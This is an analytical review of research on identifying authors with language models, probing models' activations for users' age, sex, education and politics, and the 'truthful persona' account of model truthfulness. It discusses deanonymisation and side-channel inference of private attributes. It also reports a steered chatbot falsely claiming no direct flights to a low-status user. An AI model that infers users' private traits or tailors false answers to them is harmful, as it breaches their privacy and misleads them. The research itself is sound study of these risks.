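A method that is good at comparing two texts can still be poor at searching a large collection. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested both tasks in *AuthBench*, using texts in ten languages. They compared 47 neural models with three simpler methods, none of which were trained on the benchmark. For the language models, they averaged each model's final activations over a text and measured how similar the averages were for different texts, rather than asking the models who wrote them.

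For verification, the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an error rate of 7.6%, compared with 21.3% for the best of the simpler methods, which counts stylistic n-grams. These rates are measured at the threshold where a method wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same proportion of pairs. For the search task, each method ranked 21,808 candidate texts by similarity to a given text. The best neural model, a small multilingual model built for comparing texts, put another text by the same author in the top five 25.8% of the time. The best large language model did so 25.4% of the time, and a TF-IDF count of character n-grams did so 19.7% of the time.

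The two sets of results are consistent because a 7.6% error rate is high for a search. At that threshold, a search among 21,808 texts would return about 1,650 false matches.

The verification result also overstates how well the models would do in most real cases. The different-author pairs were drawn from the whole collection, so many matched, say, a Japanese poem with an Arabic news report. A method can reject such a pair by language or genre alone. The benchmark therefore shows that the models' activations contain information that helps separate authors, but not how much of this information is style.

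Simple counting compared better with language models in some languages than in others. In English, TF-IDF, a counting method, succeeded in 14.6% of searches and the best language models in 27.0%. In Arabic, TF-IDF was narrowly the best of the leading methods, with 25.4% to the best neural model's 25.2%.

### Choosing from a short list

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the author of each blog post from ten candidates. It got 11 of 30 right with a basic prompt, and 26 when instructed to ignore the topic and consider features such as punctuation, rare words, humour and misspellings. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, got 15 right, and a TF-IDF method got 6. On emails from the energy company Enron, GPT-4 Turbo got 27 of 30 right with the same instructions, compared with 14 for BERT and 8 for TF-IDF.

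This is weak evidence that GPT-4 beats stylometry. Thirty texts is a very small sample, and Huang, Chen and Shu didn't train the older methods for the task, though BERT in particular normally needs such training. The emails and blog posts had also been public for years before GPT-4 was trained. Kiefer and colleagues gave GPT-5 much the same list of features for German texts, and it did worse than with a one-line question. The benefit of the longer prompt may therefore not carry over to newer models or other tasks.

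Trained counting methods can be hard to beat. In 2022, Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton found that an n-gram method was the best on five of the seven attribution datasets in VALLA, their standard collection of authorship tests. It averaged 76.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a system based on BERT. The BERT system was better at verification and on the two datasets with the most text per author. These results show why an untrained count of n-grams is too weak a baseline, but they don't settle how modern language models, which are far larger than BERT, would compare with trained counting methods.

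Miralles-González and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't involve asking a model for its opinion. A language model first rewrites the disputed text in a neutral style. It also rewrites a sample of a candidate's known writing. The researchers then show a model the candidate's sample in both versions, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measure how probable the original disputed text is as the continuation:

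score = log P(disputed text | its neutral version, candidate's sample in both versions)

The neutral version already provides most of the content, so a candidate's sample helps mainly if it shows the right style. The researchers score every candidate and choose the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two sizes of Llama and for STAR, a trained style embedding.

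| Test | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN 2011, company emails | 22.6 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| PAN 2012, fiction | 44.0 | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| PAN 2018, English fan fiction | 52.2 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| PAN 2019, English fan fiction | 72.4 | 89.0 | 76.1 |

The larger model beat STAR on all four tests without any training in authorship. STAR beat the smaller model on the three fiction tests, so the approach needs a reasonably capable model. The 2018 contest used stories set in different fictional worlds, so methods get less help from characters' names and settings. This makes it one of the better pieces of evidence that language models can measure style itself. However, the texts are old and public, and Llama may have been trained on some of them. Miralles-González and colleagues compared their method only with others that need no training on the candidates, which excluded trained n-gram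 classifiers.

### Very large groups of candidates

In 2012, more than a decade before the current models, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues used stylometry to identify who had written blog posts from among 100,000 bloggers. Their system's top match was right in just over 20% of cases. When it could leave some cases unanswered, its precision rose to over 80% and its recall fell by half, so it still correctly identified about one blogger in ten.

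Given that history, it would be misleading to read the older method's near-zero results in Lermen and colleagues' account-matching experiments as results for stylometry. The older method was an adaptation of the Netflix attack, which Narayanan also helped to develop. It doesn't measure writing style, through function words, character n-grams or anything else. To match Reddit users' earlier and later comments, it compared the forums where each person had posted. For the film forums, it compared the films people had mentioned and the ratings they seemed to give them. It gave more weight to rare matches.

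Lermen and colleagues' experiments therefore don't show that a language model would beat a modern stylometric system on the same accounts. Such a system might do badly on the Hacker News task, because a LinkedIn profile contains little ordinary prose to compare. It would have a better chance of matching two halves of a Reddit user's comments.

No stylometric method can recognise an author without candidates or writing samples, the task in Desai and colleagues' study, because methods such as Delta and n-gram classifiers need something to compare the text with. A language model can attempt it because it has already processed writing by many of the people it might name. An n-gram classifier given earlier writing by all the conference reviewers in that study might also identify a good number of them. That comparison would show how much of the model's success comes from better analysis and how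 much from having more writing to compare.

### Whether the evidence is different

Huang, Chen and Shu printed a pair of film reviews by the same person, one of a teen comedy and the other of a Stephen King adaptation. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 answered that different people had written them, and the only reason it gave was that the films were different. When the prompt included the list of stylistic features, GPT-4 gave the right answer and mentioned humour, parentheses and casual phrasing in both reviews. Judging by these explanations, the model could use either topic or style as evidence, and the prompt influenced which one it used.

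*PersonalBench* (2026) scored 1,000 machine-written imitations of 50 authors with a trained style embedding, a language model acting as a judge, and classical stylometric measures. The scores were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.07 between the main measures, so the language model's judgments can't have depended mainly on the features that the other two methods measure. The model may have relied on other features, but scores that are mostly noise would also be unrelated. The methods might also agree more about real people's writing than about imitations.

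A more direct test would combine a language model's guesses with those of a well-trained n-gram classifier. If the combination is clearly more accurate on new authors than either method alone, each must be using information that the other misses. Researchers could then repeat the test on texts with the revealing facts removed. If adding the language model no longer improved accuracy, its earlier contribution would have come from those facts. If it still improved accuracy, the model would probably be measuring some aspect of style that the n-gram counts miss.

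## How information about the writer is represented inside a model

A language model that estimates a writer's age when asked may not do so otherwise. Researchers therefore look for information about the writer in the model's activations and test whether it affects the next word the model predicts.

### Andreas's agent models

In 2022, Andreas argued that language models, during ordinary prediction, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer. He also argued that these representations influence what the models write next, much as people's beliefs and aims influence what they write.

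Andreas demonstrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and a third believe another set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without any information about the authors, then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the fifth token. The probe identified the type of author for 98% of new articles.

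That is probably about as good as any method could do. If the two sets don't overlap and each proposition is a single token, one in 16 of the authors who believe everything will happen to start with five propositions from the same set. At that point, no method can tell them from the text apart from authors who believe only that set.

Andreas tested whether the network used this information by replacing its starting activations with the average from articles by authors who believe only A. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time.

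In the encyclopedia, only the author's type makes articles differ systematically, so learning it improves the network's predictions. Real texts also differ in topic, genre and audience, and Andreas's evidence from real text concerns narrower properties. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. But an attitude to a product is a stance, and the network could have learned it from words of praise and complaint without representing a reviewer.

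Andreas describes the existing evidence as covering narrow parts of belief and intention that are useful for specific tasks, and all of it comes from English. He doesn't think that a model as a whole is an agent with beliefs. The encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next, although it can imitate a consistent author. Models also lose track of the author they are imitating. In one of his examples, the narrator of a story had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but a version of GPT-3 continued the story by saying that she always made them grilled cheese as a child.

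His claims are about beliefs and aims. Whether models also represent a writer's age, sex or politics needs separate evidence.

### Three tests

Three tests give increasingly strong evidence that a model represents an attribute:

1. Reading: a probe can predict the attribute from the model's activations.
2. Transfer: the same probe still works on new writers and new topics, without further training.
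3. Intervention: changing the activations in the direction that stands for the attribute changes the model's output as predicted.

Researchers use the same tests for other properties, such as truthfulness, and for personas that appear in some models after fine-tuning.

A probe can pass the reading test for reasons that have little to do with the model, for example because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn to predict anything from them, given enough training examples.

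Their remedy is a control task, which they illustrate with parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A model's knowledge of grammar is no help with these labels, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

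selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a gap (called selectivity) of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a gap of 26 points. The first probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones. This is a good reason to use linear probes for author attributes too.

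A version for writers would give each person a random label and test the probe on other texts by the same people. If the probe predicted the random labels well, it would be recognising individuals, and a probe for age might be doing the same. Testing on writers who were not in the training data for the probe avoids this problem.

Control tasks don't show whether a probe relies on topic words. A probe for age that detects talk of pensions instead of age will still do badly on random labels, so its selectivity will be high. To detect this, researchers can compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the words, or use texts in which older and younger people write about the same topics.

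### The dashboard study

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the user inside the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and a user with a given age, sex, education or socioeconomic status. The instructions asked for conversations that reflected the attribute, and some allowed the user to state it.

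The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. For one kind, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation and read the activations there. The added sentence invites the model to guess, so these probes measure something close to elicited inference. The other kind read the activations at the end of the user's last message, before any invitation to guess, so it gives better evidence of implicit inference.

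Chen and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each. For sex, they shifted the activations towards "male" for one answer and "female" for the other. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which kind of user, where guessing would be right half the time. The table gives percentages, and its steering results are for the vectors from the end of the user's message.

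| Attribute | Probe accuracy after the added sentence | Probe accuracy at the end of the user's message | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Sex | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Education (three levels) | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 97 | 95 | 97 |

The probes with the added sentence were slightly more accurate, but their vectors were less effective, succeeding 80–93% of the time. The direction that best predicts an attribute is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

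The activations also contained information that the model didn't state. When Chen and colleagues asked it directly for the user's sex, it refused to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, the model's intermediate layers favoured the correct answer, but its last two layers overrode it.

The probes' accuracy is much less impressive beside a simple baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that counts of words and short character sequences in the users' messages, without a language model, predicted the four attributes with 91–98% accuracy. For age, sex and socioeconomic status, the probes with the added sentence closed only 11–27% of the gap between these counts and a perfect score. They did worse than the counts on education, and the probes at the end of the message did worse on all four attributes.

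Chen and colleagues argued that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in the model's later layers. This rise suggests that the model's processing makes the attributes easier to detect. But when the wording reveals so much, the rise doesn't show that the model has combined the clues into a guess about a person. *How High Is 0.6?* notes that the model may still have made such a guess. Settling the question would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

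The evidence that the probes transfer to real writers is limited to sex. Chen and colleagues applied their probes, without retraining them, to five comments from each of 3,044 real Reddit users. They averaged the accuracy for men and for women, so that random guessing would score 50%. The probe that used an added sentence prompting the model to guess scored 85%, and the one without it scored 70%. The model's activations therefore contained some information about the sex of real writers, but it was considerably easier to read with the prompt.

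They also built a dashboard that showed the probes' predictions during a conversation, and tested it with 19 volunteers. After six turns, the predictions of age, sex and education were right 78% of the time. This is weak evidence of transfer, because all 19 had degrees, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64.

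The study passes the intervention test for all four attributes, at least by GPT-4's judgment. But a direction that represented only the vocabulary of teenagers in the invented conversations might also produce answers that seemed suitable for teenagers, so steering doesn't entirely remove the problem of wording. Some effects are harder to explain by wording alone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

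### Newer work on chatbot users

Some more recent studies include better comparisons. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* covers 13 user attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Its method compresses information about the user into a separate vector, and probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the model's ordinary activations. The steering tests include a random vector for comparison, which helps separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the network at all.

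*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports a less clear-cut result from two collections of conversations. Probes on Gemma and Llama models predicted users' demographic groups better than random guessing, and better than always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. The paper's title suggests the same problem as with the word counts, which is that a model can respond to what people talk about without representing who they are.

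### Political perspective

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, using versions with about seven billion parameters each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, made up of the president and everyone who sat in the 2019–2021 US Congress. They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records.

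Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 has 1,024 of these. For politicians whose scores the probe had not seen, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores, so the probe put the politicians in nearly the right order. More flexible probes did hardly any better. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, and the correlation was about 0.15.

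Much of the 0.85 rank correlation could come from telling the parties apart. If two equally large parties didn't overlap on the scale, a probe that separated them perfectly but put the members of each in random order would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would also need a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore probably measured something beyond party membership, but less precisely than one might assume from the 0.85 alone.

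A model might also have memorised the voting scores, which are public. To check this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining them, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings that politically balanced groups of analysts gave the outlets for political slant. Memorised voting scores can't explain this, so the result is good evidence that the probes transfer to news outlets.

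In the intervention test, the researchers steered Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna as the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the essays' politics, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten human raters. Stronger steering towards the conservative end generally produced more conservative essays. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna, so steering accounted for about 37% of the variation in Llama 2's essays and about 15% in the others'. Beyond a certain strength, the text became incoherent. Steering also worked for essays on two events too recent to be in Llama 2's training data, so it probably did more than trigger memorised arguments.

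The study passes all three tests, but the prompt supplied the perspective by naming the politician, so the model didn't have to infer anyone's politics from their writing. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of inference when they ran a probe over essays the models had generated. The probe gave liberal scores to passages about the benefits of immigration and conservative scores to passages about its problems. These are a few examples, not a systematic test, and the probe may have been responding to each passage's stance instead of the ideology of an imagined author.

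A single left–right direction can also mix up views on different issues. Someone may favour high taxes and oppose abortion, for example. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis concepts can be confounded in this way, and extend the analysis to several political dimensions.

Adopting a political perspective also changes how models represent ordinary words. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), researchers told models to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint and compared their representations of 10,000 common English words. Representations consistent with the assigned viewpoint formed only in the second half of the models' layers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the most predictive attention heads were mainly in the middle layers, and steering the later layers had almost no effect.

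### Age in a recurrent state

Most language models store separate numbers for every token they have processed, so the stored data grows with the conversation. Some newer models replace part of this data with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that they update with each token. A service can save this state and reuse it for later requests. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone could learn about a user from the state without seeing the text.

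Researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, the comments of all 300 invented Reddit users in SynthPAI. They sampled 8,192 numbers from the model's recurrent state, or 0.17% of it, and trained a probe to predict age from them. On users left out of its training, the probe's average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training users. Its guess was within five years of the correct age for 47.7% of users, compared with 24.0% for the median. Of eight other attributes, the paper highlights sex, relationship status and education, for which the probes did better than always giving the most common answer.

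These results pass the reading test and half of the transfer test. The probe worked on new authors, but SynthPAI's users all commented in the same set of simulated threads, so the topics weren't new. Beating the median, which ignores the text, shows that the state contains information related to age, but a count of the authors' words might have done as well. The clues to age may also be more stereotyped in SynthPAI than in real writing.

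Fu and colleagues intervened on stored instructions rather than on age. They prepared pairs of conversations that gave the assistant different instructions for answering a later command. Before giving the command, they replaced one conversation's recurrent state with the other's and left the rest of the stored information unchanged. This made the other conversation's answer more likely in all 384 cases. Its log-odds rose by 1.8 on average, which multiplies the odds by about six. The recurrent state therefore influences what the model writes, but the experiment shows only that the model uses it to store instructions.

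Another of their experiments comes closer to a causal test for age. It used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, an IBM model in which each token activates only some parts of the network. The researchers gave the model recurrent states from different authors' comments, kept the rest of its stored information the same, and had it process identical public text. The states affected which parts of the network ran, and so how long the processor drew power. The researchers estimated the ages of 60 authors from repeated power measurements alone, with an average error of 7.78 years, compared with 11.33 years for guessing the median age. So information related to an author's age affected the model's later computation, even on text unrelated to that author. The researchers did not test whether shifting the state towards an older or younger author would change the words the model produced.

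## The truthful persona hypothesis

Writers also differ in how often they are right. A language model's training data includes text from both health agencies and conspiracy websites, with no labels showing which to believe. Researchers can still often separate true statements from false ones with a linear probe on a model's activations, so training leaves some information about truth there, although one might expect the model to simply repeat the most frequent claim.

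*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that this happens because models group sources together. A source that is right about vaccines is usually right about the moon landing too, and its style may resemble that of other accurate sources. A model that represents this group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, could predict what an accurate writer would say on many subjects. The proposal builds on Andreas's claim that models represent the beliefs of a text's writer.

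"Truthful" here means consistent with what most experts in a field accept. The hypothesis covers popular errors that appear in the training data, such as myths and conspiracy theories, but not errors that a model makes up.

### Personas, agents and text

Joshi and colleagues call each source an agent and assume that text arises in two steps. A persona, λ, gives rise to agents. Each agent, θ, has its own beliefs and style, and produces a text, x:

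θ ~ p(θ | λ)

x ~ p(x | θ)

The symbol ~ stands for a random draw from the distribution that follows it. The probability of a text is then a sum over all personas and all the agents within each one:

P(x) = sum over all λ of [P(λ) × sum over all θ of P(θ | λ) × P(x | θ)]

The earlier formula for guessing a writer's type had only one level. Adding a second level makes evidence about one subject useful for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sources share a truthful persona and get any given fact right 90% of the time, while the other half get it right 10% of the time. After a source makes one correct statement about vaccines, the chance that it belongs to the truthful persona rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that it is right about the moon landing rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If accuracy on the two subjects were unrelated, the chance that it is right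 about the moon landing would stay at 50%.

A model can make this calculation without labels marking which statements are true. It needs only the pattern that a source's view of vaccines usually predicts its view of the moon landing. But the same process would group together the followers of any consistent set of beliefs, including astrology.

The truthful persona hypothesis is that models infer a persona from the text so far, represent it in their activations and write to match it, and that they can do this only if truthful sources have features in common.

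### Predicting a false answer from the question

To test the first claim, Joshi and colleagues used the 817 questions from Lin, Hilton and Evans's *TruthfulQA* (2021). Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a popular misconception. They gave the questions to Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, and recorded its activations as it processed each question, before it answered. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose then judged whether each answer was true. In *TruthfulQA*, this kind of judge was 90–96% accurate on answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on.

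They then trained linear probes to predict, from the question's activations alone, whether the answer would be true. The best probe, at layer 17, had a weighted average F1 of about 65% across true and false answers. Random guessing would get about 51% if 39% of Alpaca's answers were true, as in a later part of the study. The probe did no better than guessing on the instructions before every question, and it improved as the model processed more of the question.

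Alpaca hadn't written anything at that point, so the probe can't have been detecting whether a finished answer was true. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. For example, someone who asks why cracking your knuckles causes arthritis probably believes that it does, and a model that continues the text consistently with that belief will give a false answer.

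The effect is modest. Joshi and colleagues report that their probes were at most about 70% accurate, while always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time. The probes may also have measured how likely Alpaca was to know the answer, rather than anything about personas. To check whether topic alone could explain the result, they tested the six largest question categories separately, and the probes beat guessing in five. But even among questions on the same topic, Alpaca may be more likely to know some answers than others.

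### Training on true or false answers

In the next experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA, one on true answers and the other on false ones, and tested both on the remaining 164 questions. They also tested both on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, after removing topics that TruthfulQA covers. The table shows the percentage of true answers, with 95% margins of error. The human judges were members of the research team.

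| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| True TruthfulQA answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False TruthfulQA answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

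The facts in the training questions were little help in answering the test questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help anyone decide whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Truthfulness also rose in categories of questions that the researchers had left out of training. They attribute this to a persona that controls truthfulness across subjects.

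The last two rows are controls, in which Alpaca trained on the same number of ordinary questions and answers. Neither set made it more truthful, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. According to Joshi and colleagues, these answers didn't strengthen the truthful persona, even though they weren't popular falsehoods, because the questions have no common wrong answers on the internet. An answer that accurate and misinformed people would both give is no evidence of which persona produced it.

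Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA data worked as well as training on four-fifths of it. Putting 20 examples in the prompt also helped, without any training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has, since teaching it new facts should take more examples. But a few examples would also be enough to teach a simple habit.

### "No" as a clue

The habit could be to say no. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many TruthfulQA questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of truthfulness tests, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as negation, hedging and length, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without access to the questions.

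That figure is for a version of TruthfulQA with two possible answers per question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's creators responded with the two-answer version, which *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* describes as less open to such tricks.

Alpaca generated its own answers, so it had no options to compare. But it was trained on answers from TruthfulQA, and it could have learned from them to contradict the assumption in a question. This works on any subject, so it would also raise the score on unfamiliar categories. Training on false answers could have taught it to accept the assumption instead.

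The BIG-bench results are therefore important, but they are mixed. Training on true answers raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, or about four more questions out of 83, well within the margins of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, a drop too large to put down to chance. So the evidence that falsehood carries over to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does. (Research on emergent misalignment has since found that narrow fine-tuning can have much broader effects.) Even the drop isn't decisive, because a model that had learned to agree with the question would score lower on any set of misconceptions.

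A cleaner test would train a model on questions whose true and false answers look alike. *Judging by the Cover* includes a subset of 476 answer pairs on which the surface classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%. The test would also need a different model or harder questions. TruthfulQA's creators estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was already close to human performance on the two-answer version, so a current model would give few false answers to study.

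### Arithmetic with two sets of rules

The second claim is about training data, which researchers can't easily change for a large model, so Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations attributed to invented agents. Each equation starts with a symbol for the agent, followed by two numbers, an operator and a result.

Every operator has two meanings, and the researchers randomly designate one as true. Suppose the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction. A truthful agent will usually write op(3,2) = 5, and an untruthful one op(3,2) = 1. No agent is perfectly consistent, but truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful ones at most 20% of the time.

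The main experiment had seven agents and four operators:

1. Agents A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators.
2. Agents D, E, F and G wrote equations with only the first three. D was untruthful on all of them, G was truthful on all of them, and E and F were in between.
3. After training, the researchers asked the network to complete equations in which D, E, F and G used the fourth operator.

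In one version of the training data, A and B were truthful and C was untruthful on every operator, so the truthful agents formed a cluster. The network then gave mostly true answers for G and mostly false ones for D on the fourth operator, although its training data had no equations in which either agent used it.

In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The training data still included true answers for every operator, but no group of agents was truthful on all of them. The clear pattern disappeared, and the network gave false answers even for G. The agent most like G in the training data shared some of G's true beliefs but was untruthful on the fourth operator.

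A separate experiment used probes to predict whether the network's next answer would be true. The researchers trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful cluster, whether there were 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators.

These results are good evidence that a network can extend an agent's behaviour to a new subject if similar agents exist in its training data. They are weaker evidence about truth. The network learned which agents agree with one another, but the researchers chose at random which interpretation to call true, so the same network would have passed the test if they had swapped the labels.

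The agent symbols also make the task much easier than it is with real text. The network can learn G's habits over thousands of equations and use them when the symbol appears, while a model reading an unsigned web page has to infer from the words what sort of person wrote it. Real sources also disagree more, since accurate ones don't share every belief. In real text, a true answer may be easier or harder to compute than a false one, whereas Joshi and colleagues made the two equally difficult.

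### Two answers in the same activations

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the network selects a persona and then calculates one answer, or calculates both answers and then selects one. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the activations at the equals sign and another to read the false one. Because an answer can have several digits, each probe predicted the first digit at which the two answers differed.

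For equations with the unfamiliar fourth operator, probes could read the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96% of the time, depending on the agent. Comparison probes, trained to read the answer to an unrelated operation, succeeded only 45–48% of the time for true answers and 24–25% for false ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers, whichever kind of agent is writing, and picks one according to the persona. If large models work this way, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they pick, without teaching them new answers.

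The training data may have made this result almost unavoidable. An untruthful agent gives the true answer up to a fifth of the time, so the best prediction always gives some probability to both answers. The probes read the network's last layer, just before it produces these probabilities, where both answers have to be available. The experiment shows that the network encodes both answers, but it doesn't show how the network selects between them, because nobody changed the activations to see whether the answer switched.

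### False statements in the same document

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give an explanation that doesn't require agents. They assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model can then improve its predictions by tracking whether the text so far has been accurate.

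Each of their training examples contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. Both were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise random values replaced them both. With many possible values, knowing which kind of example it is reduces the average penalty for predicting the second fact by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a single-layer network learned to separate true examples from false. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

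A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. It compares the word after "the capital of France" with the "Paris" it has memorised. If the word is "Paris", parts of the activations cancel out. If it is "Rome", those parts remain, and when a later step rescales the activations to a standard size, they shrink the signal for the next fact, so the network predicts that fact less confidently.

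There were no agent symbols or differences in style, so a network can develop a variable for truth without either. The result also makes the author less important. False statements can appear together because the writer is unreliable, but also because the text is fiction or a list of popular myths.

Larger models are also sensitive to nearby falsehoods. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting its activations from "false" towards "true" tended to make the correct ending more likely again. The Alpaca experiments lacked this kind of intervention, although it was tested only on facts about which languages people speak.

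The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is less convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But in such labels, a false event is normally one that the article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike didn't take place would contain a "false" event. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether inaccurate writers repeat their errors.

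### Errors that have nothing in common

A model may also favour true answers because wrong answers differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Nothing identified the source of either solution. A network that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and divide the other 50% among the incorrect ones.

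With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the figure was 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came from differences in length. Larger networks, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. A common way of measuring the preference for correct answers greatly overstates it. When the correct solution is compared with only the one incorrect solution in the training data, the correct solution's share is 77.6%, because a network that can't predict the error spreads its probability over many wrong answers.

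Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for correct answers depends on how compactly a network can describe the errors, and makes no claims about commercial models. One set of problems with a single false rule also produced a small preference for correct answers, so consistent errors don't always eliminate it.

Popular misconceptions are mostly consistent errors, since people who believe the same myth give the same wrong answer. Disagreement among errors would therefore do little to help a model avoid these misconceptions, and this is where grouping sources could help. The two explanations are compatible and may apply to different kinds of mistakes.

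### One direction for truth or several

A more direct explanation is that models represent whether a statement is correct, whoever wrote it. A probe trained on one kind of statement should then work on other kinds, but it should also do so if models represent a single truthful persona that covers every subject.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on the layer. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect by layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10, they classified almost all true statements containing "not" as false and almost all false ones as true. The probes were responding to some surface feature of the wording, and classified both kinds of statement correctly only from the middle layers on. A usable direction for arithmetic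 and counting appeared in even later layers.

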